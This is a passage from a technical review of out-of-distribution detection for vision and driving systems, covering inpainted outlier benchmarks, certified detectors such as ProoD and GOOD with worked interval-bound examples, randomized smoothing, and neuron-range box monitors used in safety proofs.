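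The researchers put the same 25 kinds of object into three sets of street pictures: Cityscapes, Indian streets, and European streets in bad weather or at night, so any difference between the three should come mainly from the scenes. The table gives the false-alarm rates of two detectors trained on pasted objects, again at the threshold that catches 95% of the unknown pixels.

| Test pictures | Mask2Anomaly | RPL |
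|---|---|---|
| Inpainted objects, Cityscapes | 0.5% | 0.7% |
| Inpainted objects, Indian streets | 1.0% | 1.8% |
| Inpainted objects, bad weather and night | 6.2% | 2.6% |
| Real objects, Fishyscapes Lost and Found | 13.1% | 3.2% |
| Real objects, SegmentMeIfYouCan obstacle track | 0.4% | 0.3% |
| Real objects, SegmentMeIfYouCan anomaly track | 3.3% | 18.1% |

Bad weather and darkness raised Mask2Anomaly's false-alarm rate twelvefold, although the objects were the same. De Jorge and colleagues conclude that a test should use scenes like the training images, because otherwise nobody can tell whether the object or the background caused the detector's errors. That is good advice for finding the cause of a failure, but a detector in a car that drives in snow still needs to be tested in snow.

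The inpainted objects on Cityscapes were much easier to detect than the real ones in Lost and Found, the set with the most similar scenes. This is probably in part because the Lost and Found objects are very small. Which detector is better also differs across the three sets of real objects, so no single set of inpainted pictures could predict the better detector on all three.

Loiseau, Vu and colleagues (2023), in *Reliability in Semantic Segmentation*, measured how well results on generated outliers agree with results on real ones. They inpainted 42 kinds of object, including bathtubs and flamingos, into Cityscapes pictures and tested 40 segmentation networks on these and on the real pictures in the anomaly track. They used two simple outlier scores, the entropy of the class probabilities and the largest raw output. Across networks, results on inpainted and real objects had a correlation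 of around 0.8 for several measures, including AUROC and the false-alarm rate. If the results followed a two-dimensional bell curve, the inpainted test would put about one pair of networks in five in the wrong order. That is good enough to discard poor candidates early, which is the use Loiseau and colleagues recommend.

The figure of 0.8 applies to 656 pictures, out of 23,040, that people had selected for realism. Agreement was weaker across the full set. The figure also comes from ordinary segmentation networks, and purpose-built detectors such as Mask2Anomaly might behave differently.

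Loiseau and colleagues also generated whole scenes in new weather. The networks' segmentation performance on the best generated fog images had a correlation of 0.89 with their performance on real fog, compared with 0.70 for a fixed fog corruption.

More recent test sets are designed for variety. For *ClimaOoD*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) generated street scenes in six weather and lighting conditions, including clear weather and night, and inpainted 93 kinds of object, scaled to suit their distance. People then chose 1,200 pictures for the test set. The average false-alarm rate of four detectors rose from 7.8% in clear weather to 11.0% in adverse conditions. Liu and colleagues also show that training on their pictures improves detection of real objects, but this is weak evidence that the pictures make a good test, because in the experiments by Loiseau and colleagues, unselected pictures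 were as useful as selected ones for training but clearly worse for testing.

*AD4AD* (2026) uses AnoVox, a dataset made in a driving simulator, because its objects stand in relevant parts of the road. The paper criticises older datasets for using artificial objects or for placing objects where no car would drive.

### Checking that a generated outlier is a fair test

**Realism.** De Jorge and colleagues asked people to compare pictures in which the software had placed the object on the road with pictures in which it had chosen a random position. People preferred the road in 43% of cases and the random position in 18%, and had no clear preference in the rest. Neither kind of picture was compared with a photograph. Selecting pictures by hand, as was done for the 656 pictures, checks realism more directly, but it kept fewer than 3% of the pictures, and the people selecting them may favour objects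 that look the way they expect.

**Whether the image is an outlier.** Contamination by images of known classes matters more in a search than in a fixed test set. Suppose one generated image in 2,000 shows a known class. Such images would hardly affect the results on a fixed test set, but a correct detector gives them low outlier scores, so a search will tend to find them and report them as failures. Someone therefore has to check the images the search returns, though this is far less work than inspecting a whole test set.

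Automatic checks have their own biases. Mukhoti and colleagues ran a second group of classifiers on their near outliers, and the predicted classes mostly did not match the classes the images were made from. A person might still recognise an odd-looking cat that the classifiers did not. The software of de Jorge and colleagues keeps an object only if the segmentation model recognises it, so it may discard the strangest objects, which a tester would most like to keep.

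Long, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, doubt that every image can be classed as either in or out of distribution. They compare the problem to asking how many grains of sand one can remove from a heap before it stops being a heap. They instead measure how far each image is from the nearest normal ones, separately for content and for style, and report results at eight levels of each. The distances are computed with CLIP, so they miss differences that CLIP doesn't capture.

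**Traces of generation.** A detector might reject an inpainted sheep because of marks the generator left. *Fake or JPEG?* (2024) explains that GANs leave distinctive patterns in an image's fine detail, and that newer models imitate natural images more closely. Long and colleagues found that when the content was close to the normal classes, most detectors did better on generated images than on real ones, probably because of such traces. GradNorm did worse, apparently because each generated image tended to show a single object, which made the classifier more confident. Tests on generated images can therefore overstate or understate how well a detector handles real ones.

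The most useful check is to generate known objects as well as outliers. De Jorge and colleagues inserted cars and people along with the outliers, so that a detector that merely recognised inpainting would raise false alarms on them. Loiseau and colleagues inpainted cars and found that the networks responded to them much as they did to real cars, and quite differently from how they responded to inpainted outliers. *A Bias-Free Training Paradigm for More General AI-generated Image Detection* (2024) describes compressing the generated images in the same way as the real ones, so that compression marks cannot distinguish them. *SENSE-VAD* (2026), a set of simulated driving videos, adds real clips of people acting out strange behaviour near a road to expose models that have learned only the look of the simulator.

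If traces make images look more unusual to the detector, it accepted the generated outlier in spite of them and would probably accept a real object of that kind too. But if traces make images look more normal, as blur did for the three weak detectors, the detector may correctly reject a sharp photograph of the same object.

### What a search can and cannot find

A search covers only what its generator can produce, and the generator was trained on existing images. StyleGAN2 trained on house numbers produces new house numbers and sometimes noise, but not horses. An inpainting model was trained on far more images, but someone still has to name the object it should insert.

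Better generators will not necessarily remove this limit. *Common Inpainted Objects In-N-Out of Context* (2025) found that stronger inpainting models tend to lose the ability to produce the out-of-place objects a tester wants. Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *ReinDriveGen*, edited driving videos to show rare events such as cars spinning out of control. These scenes fell outside the generator's training distribution, so the researchers had to train it further to get convincing results.

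Computing time is another limit. The road sets above come from sampling objects and positions, without a search against a particular detector. A tester could combine the methods by searching over the object, its position and the diffusion model's starting noise. But 5,000 searches of 2,000 steps require 10 million images. Loiseau and colleagues needed four seconds per generated scene on an older graphics card. At that rate, the searches would take more than a year on one card, so a practical search would have to be much shorter.

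Within these limits, a failure that the search finds is a real counterexample. Engineers already use this reasoning for control systems. Peltomäki and Porres (2024), in *Learning test generators for cyber-physical systems*, train a generator to produce many different inputs that violate a stated requirement. The requirement is a formula, so software can confirm each violation, however the input was found. For an image detector, a person has to confirm that the image lies outside the operating domain. If it does, the detector fails Cheng and colleagues' domain requirement by accepting it. The developer still does not know how often such an input will occur, but can place a similar object on a test track and check whether the detector also accepts it through the vehicle's own camera.

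A search that finds nothing does not support a comparable conclusion. The sampling method would eventually reach every low-scoring region of the generator's range if it had unlimited steps, but it is not guaranteed to do so in 2,000. Yoon and colleagues accept that even a perfect result would not show that a detector catches all possible outliers. It would not even show that the detector catches everything the generator can produce, because a search scores individual images and leaves the ones between them untested.

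## A detector with a mathematical guarantee around known outliers

A mathematical proof can cover the images that a search leaves untested, if an engineer can specify the set they form. *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free* (Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein, 2021) presents ProoD, a detector with such a proof. For a given outlier, ProoD gives an upper bound on the model's confidence, called a certificate. The bound holds for every altered version of the image in which no pixel value changes by more than a set amount, ε. If the bound is below the confidence that the system requires for acceptance, the system rejects the outlier and all of these altered versions.

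In the main experiments, pixel values ran from 0 to 1 and ε was 0.01, about two and a half steps on the usual scale of 0 to 255. A CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 such values. If each can change by up to two whole steps in either direction, one certificate covers as many as 5³⁰⁷², or about 10²¹⁴⁷, different images. A person could hardly tell these images apart, but there are far too many to test individually.

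### What attacks can miss

Small changes to an image can defeat a detector that scores very well on a fixed test set. Outlier Exposure, which trains a classifier to be unsure about known outliers, separated house numbers from CIFAR-10 photographs with an AUROC of 97.3%. When Meinke and colleagues altered each house number, within the limit of 0.01, to make the network as confident as possible, the AUROC fell to zero.

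ATOM and ACET train on altered outliers to resist such attacks, and both had scored almost perfectly in earlier tests. Meinke and colleagues ran stronger attacks on the published networks, though they allowed smaller changes than the earlier tests had. ATOM's AUROC on house numbers fell to 8.6%. ACET's network for CIFAR-10 still scored 87.6%, but its network for CIFAR-100 fell to zero.

The earlier attacks probably failed because of how they search. A typical attack changes the image in whichever direction raises the confidence fastest, but a network trained to have low confidence all around an outlier may have no such direction at the starting image. The attack then stops and the network looks robust, whereas a proof of robustness does not depend on how good the attack is.

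### Carrying intervals through a network

ProoD's certificate comes from interval bound propagation (IBP), which replaces each number in a network with a lower limit v and an upper limit u. At the input, these are the pixel value minus ε and plus ε. Suppose layer k multiplies its inputs by weights W, adds b and applies a function σ that never decreases, such as a ReLU. The new limits are

u_k = σ(W⁺ u_{k−1} + W⁻ v_{k−1} + b)

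v_k = σ(W⁺ v_{k−1} + W⁻ u_{k−1} + b)

where W⁺ keeps only the positive weights and W⁻ only the negative ones, with zeros elsewhere. A positive weight gives its largest result when its input is largest, and a negative weight when its input is smallest.

A made-up network with two input pixels and one hidden neuron illustrates the steps. It estimates the probability that an image is in-distribution.

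1. The pixels are 0.5 and 0.2, and each may change by 0.1. Their intervals are [0.4, 0.6] and [0.1, 0.3].
2. The hidden neuron has weights 2 and −1. Its value is at most 2 × 0.6 − 0.1 = 1.1 and at least 2 × 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.5. Both limits are positive, so the ReLU leaves them unchanged.
3. The output has weight −3 and bias 1, so the smallest hidden value gives the largest output: 1 − 3 × 0.5 = −0.5. This output, g, is the logit.
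4. The formula 1/(1 + e^(−g)) turns the logit into a probability, which is at most 0.378.

For the unaltered pixels, the logit is −1.4 and the probability is 0.198. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) calculates the hidden value's interval from a centre and a width instead. The centre is 0.8, and the value can move by (2 + 1) × 0.1 = 0.3 either way, which gives the same interval.

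The limits in this example are exact, because the pixels 0.4 and 0.3 produce a logit of −0.5. In larger networks the limits can be too wide, because IBP ignores how neurons' values depend on each other. If two hidden neurons both copy a pixel that lies between 0.4 and 0.6, their difference is always zero, but IBP gives limits of −0.2 and 0.2. The excess width can grow from layer to layer, so developers also compute the limits during training, so that the network learns weights that keep them narrow.

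### GOOD and its cost in accuracy

*Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data* (Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein, 2020) introduced the first version of the idea, a method called GOOD that applies IBP to the classifier itself. GOOD bounds the difference between every pair of class outputs, combines these bounds into one upper limit on the confidence, and trains the classifier to keep that limit low around outliers. For one outlier, a photograph of a chimpanzee, which belongs to none of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, GOOD guaranteed that no change within 0.01 could raise the confidence in any class above 22.7%. With ten classes, the highest confidence is always at least 10%.

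The outliers used for training came from a collection of tens of millions of web images, and some of them showed CIFAR-10 classes even after the researchers had removed the CIFAR images themselves. If a supposed outlier shows a lorry, the network can hardly lower its confidence around that image without also losing confidence on lorries it should recognise. One version of GOOD therefore applies the worst-case penalty only to the easiest 80% of the outliers in each training batch.

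IBP also restricted GOOD to fairly shallow networks, because the limits become too loose in deep ones. The original networks classified about 90% of CIFAR-10 photographs correctly. When Meinke and colleagues retrained GOOD with a different outlier collection, its accuracy was about 87%, compared with 95% for an ordinary network. On CIFAR-100, they could not get GOOD's accuracy above 25%.

### A small certified network beside an ordinary classifier

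ProoD avoids this loss by leaving the classifier uncertified. A second, much smaller network, the discriminator, estimates the probability p(i|x) that image x is in-distribution, and only this network needs certified limits. ProoD then mixes the classifier's answer with a uniform guess over the K classes:

p(y|x) = p(i|x) · p(y|x, i) + (1 − p(i|x)) · 1/K

Here p(y|x, i) is the classifier's probability for class y. If the discriminator is sure that the image is an outlier, every class gets 1/K, whatever the classifier's output. Since p(y|x, i) can never exceed 1, the final confidence is at most

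1/K + (1 − 1/K) · max p(i|x′)

where x′ ranges over all permitted versions of the image. With ten classes and the 0.378 from the worked example, the certificate is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.378 = 0.44. The mixing never changes which class has the highest probability, so it has no effect on accuracy.

Meinke and colleagues train the discriminator first. Its loss function uses normal images as they are, but for each outlier it uses the IBP upper limit ḡ(z) instead of the actual logit g(z):

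average of log(1 + e^(−g(x))) over normal images + average of log(1 + e^(ḡ(z))) over outliers

The researchers then freeze the discriminator and train the classifier, also with outliers. The classifier handles most ordinary outliers, and the discriminator limits the damage when someone alters an outlier to fool the classifier. A developer can also add a discriminator to a classifier already in use, though the guarantees were weaker when the researchers trained the two separately.

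The discriminator alone is a poor detector. It is trained as if outliers were as common as normal images, so it tends to give both low probabilities. To compensate, Meinke and colleagues add a constant to its logit (3 for CIFAR-10), which improves ordinary detection but weakens the guarantee. In the worked example, adding 3 would raise the highest possible logit from −0.5 to 2.5 and the certificate from 0.44 to 0.93.

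### Guaranteed AUROC

The guaranteed AUROC is the probability that a random normal image has a higher confidence than the certificate of a random outlier. Suppose three normal images have confidences of 0.95, 0.70 and 0.40, and two outliers have confidences of 0.20 and 0.30. Every normal image has a higher confidence than either outlier, so the ordinary AUROC is 100%. If the outliers' certificates are 0.44 and 0.80, the normal image's confidence is higher than the outlier's certificate in only three of the six pairs, so the guaranteed AUROC is 50%.

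The worst-case AUROC is at least the guaranteed AUROC and at most the AUROC under the best attack the researchers found. The table shows both limits for networks trained on CIFAR-10, with house numbers as outliers and ε = 0.01.

| Method | Classification accuracy | Ordinary AUROC | AUROC under attack | Guaranteed AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier Exposure | 94.91% | 97.3% | 0.0% | 0% |
| ATOM, retrained | 93.63% | 94.4% | 24.1% | 0% |
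| GOOD, worst-case penalty on 80% of outliers | 87.39% | 90.8% | 76.8% | 43.4% |
| GOOD, worst-case penalty on all outliers | 86.96% | 62.6% | 36.3% | 34.9% |
| ProoD's discriminator alone | does not classify | 72.6% | 66.4% | 65.6% |
| ProoD | 94.99% | 98.3% | 54.1% | 53.3% |

ProoD is as accurate as Outlier Exposure and slightly better at detecting unaltered house numbers. Its two worst-case figures are less than a percentage point apart, so a tighter proof could barely improve the guarantee for this network. GOOD's 80% version did better than ProoD under attack, but its true worst case could be anywhere from 43.4% to 76.8%. These tests can't separate the effect of a weak attack from that of a loose proof.

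A guaranteed AUROC of 53.3% is still low, since a detector that gave every image the same score would get 50% if ties counted as half. ProoD's advantage is combining this guarantee with an ordinary AUROC of 98.3%.

Meinke and colleagues also tested ProoD on Restricted ImageNet, which contains larger photographs of nine kinds of animal. They describe the results as the first worst-case guarantees for OOD detection on high-resolution images. ProoD's accuracy was 97.25%, compared with 97.10% for Outlier Exposure. The last two columns below show results at a fixed threshold that accepts 95% of normal images.

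| Training images | Outliers | Ordinary AUROC | Guaranteed AUROC | Outliers missed | Proved limit on misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 98.3% | 53.3% | 9.1% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 89.8% | 46.1% | 48.0% | 99.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | House numbers | 91.5% | 19.7% | 37.6% | 100% |
| Restricted ImageNet | Flowers | 96.9% | 57.5% | 18.5% | 100% |
| Restricted ImageNet | Aircraft | 99.8% | 67.4% | 0.5% | 100% |
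| Restricted ImageNet | Cars | 99.9% | 65.7% | 0.0% | 100% |
| Restricted ImageNet | Smooth noise | 98.6% | 52.7% | 0.0% | 100% |

### No useful bound at a fixed threshold

A vehicle must run its detector at one threshold, so the proved limit on misses matters more for a safety case than the guaranteed AUROC. In nearly every row that limit is 100%, which any detector satisfies. The guaranteed AUROC can still be above 50%. If every outlier could reach the median confidence of normal images, the guaranteed AUROC would be 50%, but all the outliers could pass a threshold that accepts 95% of normal images.

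A tighter proof would not help ProoD here, because at this threshold the attacks found an accepted version of practically every house number and of every outlier in the Restricted ImageNet tests. The discriminator alone has proven limits on the miss rate below 100%, such as 84.9% for house numbers and 63.7% for cars, but it already misses 76.9% of unaltered house numbers and 51.7% of unaltered cars.

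Meinke and colleagues conclude that none of the methods they compared can provide a non-trivial bound on the miss rate. Franco, Korth and colleagues (2023) later reported a 72% bound on the miss rate for the original GOOD network in *Diffusion Denoised Smoothing for Certified and Adversarial Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection*. That figure is an average over outlier sets that included pure noise, which GOOD can reject with near certainty, and GOOD also has lower accuracy.

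### Inputs far from all the data

ProoD also has a guarantee that doesn't require a list of outliers. An ordinary ReLU network becomes ever more confident as an input moves away from the training data in almost any direction. Far from the data, the network acts as a linear function, like the autoencoders, so the differences between its outputs keep growing.

ProoD prevents this by making all the weights in the discriminator's output layer negative. The hidden values that feed this layer come from ReLUs, so they cannot be negative. If at least one of them keeps growing as an input x is multiplied by an ever larger number β, the logit falls without limit. The probability p(i|βx) then approaches zero and the confidence approaches 1/K.

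In the worked example, the input (0.5, 0.2) has a hidden value of 0.8. Multiplying the input by 10 raises the hidden value to 8 and lowers the logit to 1 − 3 × 8 = −23, so the confidence is practically 10%. The input (0.2, 0.5) does not meet the theorem's condition. The ReLU replaces its hidden value, 2 × 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.1, with zero, and does so for every β. The logit therefore stays at 1 and the certificate at 0.76 at any distance. Meinke and colleagues searched their real discriminator for such directions, but even in the worst of 100 attempts the probability fell to zero.

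The theorem has little practical value for a camera because pixel values have a fixed range. Franco and colleagues make the same point about inputs in general.

Diop and Plantevit (2026), in *Differentiable Interval Bottlenecks for Interpretable Anomaly Detection in Numerical Data*, prove a related result within a fixed range. Their autoencoder learns an interval of normal values for each feature in a table of numbers. They prove that a point beyond all the learned intervals in every feature that matters has a reconstruction error above a certain limit, and the proof requires no example outliers. But it does not cover points with only a few abnormal features, which Diop and Plantevit consider the more realistic kind of anomaly. The proof also requires a restricted decoder, whereas the main accuracy results come from an unrestricted one that lacks the guarantee.

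### Which images a certificate covers

ProoD's certificates apply only around the outliers it is given. A certificate for one photograph of a horse covers versions of that photograph in which no pixel value changes by more than 0.01. It doesn't cover the same horse a step further to the left, because the pixels along its outline would change by far more. Even mild camera noise can exceed the limit, since noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 changes about a third of the pixel values by more than that. So the developer still has to choose the outliers, with the circularity that this brings. A proof about every input that a detector accepts would have to start from the accepted region instead.

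The guarantees did extend to outlier sets that ProoD had not trained on. This evidence is useful but statistical. The researchers computed certificates for 1,000 images of house numbers, from which a reader can infer what the certificates for other house numbers would probably be. Some of the new sets also overlapped in subject with the training outliers. For Restricted ImageNet, those outliers were all the other ImageNet photographs, including cars and airliners, so the tests on cars and aircraft used new pictures of familiar kinds of object.

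The certificates also don't limit false alarms, only misses, so small changes to a normal image could still make ProoD reject it. Meinke and colleagues chose this because robustness around normal images usually reduces accuracy.

A certificate is most useful when the hazard is a simple set of images. For example, a failed camera might send only very dark frames, with every pixel value between 0 and 0.02. These are exactly the images within 0.01 of a uniform frame with the value 0.01, so one certificate below the acceptance threshold would prove that the detector rejects all of them. This proof would be useful because some otherwise strong detectors accepted all-black frames in earlier tests. Hazards such as horses, fallen cargo and street-market crowds can't be defined by pixel values in this way.

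### Certified detection since ProoD

Meinke and colleagues compared ten certified discriminators of different sizes and found no tendency for larger ones to give better guarantees. Later researchers have mostly looked for alternatives to IBP. According to Franco and colleagues, its bounds become too wide to use in larger networks.

Their alternative, randomized smoothing, works with any network. The tester adds random noise to an image many times, here 10,000, and averages the network's outputs. This average cannot change quickly as the image changes. If the averaged confidence p is above 0.5 and the noise has standard deviation σ, then

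new confidence ≤ p + √(2/π) · Φ⁻¹(p)

for every change with a total length below σΦ⁻¹(p). The length is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. With p = 0.6 and σ = 0.12, the limit is 0.80 for changes shorter than 0.03. Changing every value in a CIFAR-10 image by 0.01 would be a change of length 0.55, so this certificate does not cover it. The guarantee also holds only with high probability, and only for the averaged network.

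Franco and colleagues report a guaranteed AUROC of 89.0% on CIFAR-10, but this figure is not comparable with ProoD's because their calculation treats uncertified outliers as if they were safely rejected. Their rule gives no certificate to an outlier with an averaged confidence of 0.5 or less, and they gave such images a score of zero. They also report a guaranteed AUROC of 97.6% for one version of ATOM under changes within 0.01, which cannot be right as printed because their own attack lowered the AUROC to 62.8%. A developer who relies on a certified figure should at least check that no attack gets below it.

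*Out-of-Distribution Data*, a 2024 survey, found little work on provable guarantees for OOD detection and called for more. It also notes that such guarantees hold only for a specific set of inputs. Researchers have since applied smoothing to related problems. *Adversarially Robust Industrial Anomaly Detection Through Diffusion Model* (2024) certifies the robustness of a detector that looks for defects in factory products, using images of 256 by 256 pixels. But the noise that smoothing needs can also hide a small defect. *Fortifying Time Series* (2026) certifies detectors for sequences of measurements against changes that include small shifts in timing.

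Some recent progress on larger photographs rests on experiments rather than proofs. In one example, *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing*, Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio (2026) take the median score over noisy copies of an image and also measure how much the scores vary. They report AUROCs under attack up to 40 points above those of earlier methods. They tested ordinary detection on ImageNet, but ran their attack tests on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

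Other researchers use a Lipschitz constant, a number that limits how fast a network's output can change with its input. *Scalable, Explainable and Provably Robust Anomaly Detection with One-Step Flow Matching* (2025) proves such a limit for an anomaly score. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to networks as large as ResNet-50 and the vision transformer ViT-B/16, trained on all 1,000 ImageNet classes. Its detector looks for normal images that someone has altered to change the predicted class.

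The proof uses the margin, the gap between the network's highest and second-highest outputs. If a change of length at most ε switches the predicted class, the resulting margin is at most √2·L·ε. A detector that rejects every input with a margin at or below this limit therefore catches every such attack. Nobody has a useful value of L for ordinary large networks, so the detector estimates it near each image. On a standard CIFAR-10 network, it rejected every successful attack in the tests, but the proof applied to only 62% to 82% of them. A car could not check whether the proof applies, because the check requires the unaltered image, which only a tester has.

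This kind of certificate doesn't guarantee that the detector will reject an unaltered image of a horse. If the network confidently calls the horse a pedestrian, the margin is large and the detector accepts the image. False alarms can also be a serious problem. With changes of length up to 0.5, one version of the detector rejected 93.6% of normal CIFAR-10 images, and specially training the classifier reduced this to 32.2%.

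A certificate can hold even when the detector fails at its main task. *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) studies detectors that keep learning from the inputs they receive. The paper's certificates limit false alarms and the share of outliers that the detector mistakenly learns from. In a stress test, an attacker moved outliers closer to normal data. Both certificates held, and the false-alarm rate averaged 4.5%, but the share of outliers detected fell from 61.5% to 0.4%.

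None of these image experiments certified a detector on street scenes, although Zhang and colleagues name driving as a possible use. ProoD's design would let a developer put a small certified discriminator beside a driving network of any size. But the discriminator gives one probability for the whole image, and a distant horse may cover only a tiny part of an otherwise normal street scene. To mark the horse, a developer would need certified limits for each region, and training outliers as small and varied as the objects on real roads.

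## Neuron-range monitors used as assumptions in a proof

To prove something about every input a detector accepts, an engineer needs an exact description of the accepted region in a form that proof software can use. Neuron-range monitors provide one because their limits on the neurons in a hidden layer form a box.

Two groups independently developed box monitors at about the same time, according to a tutorial by Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan (2023), *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)*. One wanted to detect images of unknown classes. The other was trying to prove that a driving network was safe and needed an assumption that the car could check while driving.

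### How to build a box

The developer runs the trained network on the training data and records the lowest and highest value of each neuron in one layer, usually a layer close to the output. A small buffer δ widens the range at both ends, so the limits for neuron i are

m_i = lowest recorded value − δ

M_i = highest recorded value + δ

The monitor rejects an input if any neuron falls outside its range.

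Suppose the layer has two neurons, a and b, and three training images give the pairs (0, 1), (1, 2) and (2, 3). Without a buffer, the ranges are [0, 2] for a and [1, 3] for b. The monitor rejects an image that produces (1, 4). It accepts one that produces (2, 1) because both values are in range, even though a and b always rose together in training.

Several smaller boxes leave less of this empty space. Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling (2019), in *Outside the Box*, take the training images that the network classifies correctly, group similar ones within each class, and build one box per group. In operation, the monitor accepts an image if its neuron values fall in at least one box of the predicted class. Wu, Falcone and Bensalem (2021), in *Customizable Reference Runtime Monitoring of Neural Networks using Resolution Boxes*, give an example in which a single box around five points has an area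 of 0.72, while two boxes around the points' two natural groups have a total area of 0.09. Their monitor also builds boxes from images the network misclassifies, and returns "uncertain" when an input falls in both kinds of box.

The tutorial also describes monitors that tolerate a fixed number of neurons outside their ranges. If the limit is two, the monitor rejects an input only when three or more neurons are out of range. This prevents a single unusual neuron from causing a false alarm.

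### From the box to a proof

In assume-guarantee verification, engineers prove that a component is safe if a stated assumption holds, and check the assumption separately. In *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2019) proposed using the box of neuron ranges as the assumption and checking it with the monitor at runtime.

Suppose the network in the example computes its output from the two neurons as 2a − b + 1. The output is largest at a = 2 and b = 1, where it equals 4, and smallest at a = 0 and b = 3, where it equals −2. The argument then has three steps:

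1. The monitor accepts an image only if a is in [0, 2] and b is in [1, 3].
2. Every pair of values in these ranges gives an output between −2 and 4.
3. Therefore every accepted image gives an output between −2 and 4.

The argument does not depend on where the image came from. It holds for a picture of a horse, the output of a failed sensor or a deliberate attack, whether or not anyone foresaw such an input.

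In a real network, several layers follow the monitored one, so the engineer uses software to search the box for a point that leads to an unsafe output. If an exact search finds none, that proves the property. Interval bound propagation could also bound the output, but more loosely. The search doesn't have to cover the pixels or the earlier layers, which hold most of a large network's neurons. Cheng and colleagues explain that searching all possible images is less useful even when feasible, because it always turns up counterexamples that experts dismiss as unrealistic, such as pictures without texture.

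Many safety requirements depend on what the picture shows. For example, the network should never suggest steering far to the left when the road bends to the right. Nobody can write "the road bends to the right" as a rule about pixels, so Cheng and colleagues train a small classifier to recognise right-hand bends from the values in the monitored layer. The software then searches only the points that this classifier labels as bends. If a share γ of all images show a bend that the classifier misses, the guarantee holds only with probability 1 − γ.

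They tried this on an Audi network that suggests a car's next waypoint and orientation, using data from a stretch of the German A9 motorway. They proved that the network never suggests steering far left when the road bends right, but could not prove that it never suggests steering straight ahead on such a bend. They suspect the cause is the network itself.

A proof can also fail because the box is too large. Suppose the output in the example must stay below 3. The three training images give outputs of 0, 1 and 2, but the empty corner (2, 1) gives 4, so the proof fails even if no image can produce that pair. Cheng and colleagues found that recording each neuron's lowest and highest value was often not enough, and in some cases they also recorded the range of the difference between neighbouring neurons. In the example, b − a is 1 for all three training images. If the monitor also enforces this,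 the output equals a and must lie between 0 and 2. Smaller boxes also help. Using one box around (0, 1) and (1, 2) and another at (2, 3) limits the output to between −1 and 2.

Other adjustments weaken the proof. A buffer of δ widens the output range by 3δ at each end. Tolerating one violation removes the limit on the output, because the monitor then accepts any value of a as long as b stays in range. A developer who wants to tolerate violations has to prove safety for the larger region that the monitor then accepts.

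### What the guarantee leaves open

The proof shows that accepted inputs produce outputs in the safe set. It does not show that accepted inputs lie inside the operating domain (A ⊆ D) or that the network is reliable on them (A ⊆ C), and a detector should satisfy both conditions. For example, a picture of a horse might produce the pair (1, 2), as an ordinary training image did. The monitor would then accept the picture and the network would output 1, which is within the proven limits but wrong if the right output for that scene is 3. Henzinger and colleagues recognise that unknown objects can fall inside a box and suggest running another detector in parallel.

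Layers near the output may make such misses more likely. Cheng and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise traffic in neighbouring lanes from the Audi network's late layers, but it did little better than a coin toss. They explain that a network tends to discard information that its output doesn't need. If the network also discards information about an unfamiliar object, the neuron values stay in range.

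For a simple output limit such as −2 to 4, a developer could skip the proof and get the same protection in operation by rejecting any output outside the limit. The proof is still useful for the safety case because it shows before deployment that the network's output will stay within the limit for every input the monitor accepts, so the output check would never interrupt the system.

### Tight boxes and false alarms

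A tight box makes the proof easier because it contains fewer points that could lead to an unsafe output, but it also causes more false alarms. A box monitor never rejects an image that the developer used to build it, so false alarms come only from new images.

The expected false-alarm rate has a simple upper limit. Suppose the developer records the ranges from n images, and the next image comes from the same distribution. For any one neuron, the new value is equally likely to take any rank among the n + 1 values, so the chance that it sets a new minimum or maximum is at most 2/(n + 1). With d neurons and no buffer, the false-alarm rate is at most 2d/(n + 1). For 84 neurons, this limit is 16.8% with 999 images and 1.68% with 9,999. The calculation requires images that the network was not trained on, since a network may respond differently to its training images. Splitting the images among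 several boxes leaves fewer for each, which tends to raise the rate.

Henzinger and colleagues met this problem with German traffic signs, where each class had fewer than 1,000 training images. They used fewer groups and enlarged every box by 10%. In a test with five known and five unknown kinds of handwritten digit, enlarging the boxes by 9% was enough to remove all false alarms. They chose this figure from the test images, so new digits might need larger boxes. They also tried octagons, which cut off empty corners by adding limits on every pair of neurons. Boxes in four layers detected more unknown digits than octagons in one layer, raised fewer false alarms, and took 2 seconds instead of 121.

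Results on harder images are less encouraging. In the runway study by Dario and colleagues, a box monitor on an object detector's features caught about 20% of the network's errors on ordinary pictures and rejected about 8% of its correct answers.

### Boxes for larger networks

Convolutional layers, which most image networks use, are harder to monitor than the small layers in these examples. Each channel checks every position in the image for one pattern. A separate range for every position would produce a huge number of limits, and the monitor might raise an alarm just because a familiar object had moved.

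Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues (2026), in *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection*, record only three numbers per channel: its lowest value, its highest value, and the share of positions where it is active. They also replace the yes-or-no decision with a score that counts the ranges the input violates in the best-fitting box. Their rule gives 70 boxes for a class with 5,000 training images.

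The table shows the AUROC for networks trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The "far" outliers are handwritten digits, house numbers, textures and scenes. The "near" ones are small photographs of other objects.

| Monitored layers | CIFAR-10, far | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-100, far | CIFAR-100, near |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last hidden layer only | 92.5% | 90.0% | 83.5% | 79.6% |
| With the last two convolutional layers | 94.5% | 90.7% | 88.0% | 77.5% |
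| With the last four convolutional layers | 95.5% | 90.7% | 89.9% | 76.2% |

Monitoring more layers helped with far outliers but made near ones harder to detect on CIFAR-100. Yahiaoui and colleagues explain that near outliers share small-scale patterns with the normal images, so the earlier layers add mostly noise. They also report that the method remained competitive on two vision transformers.

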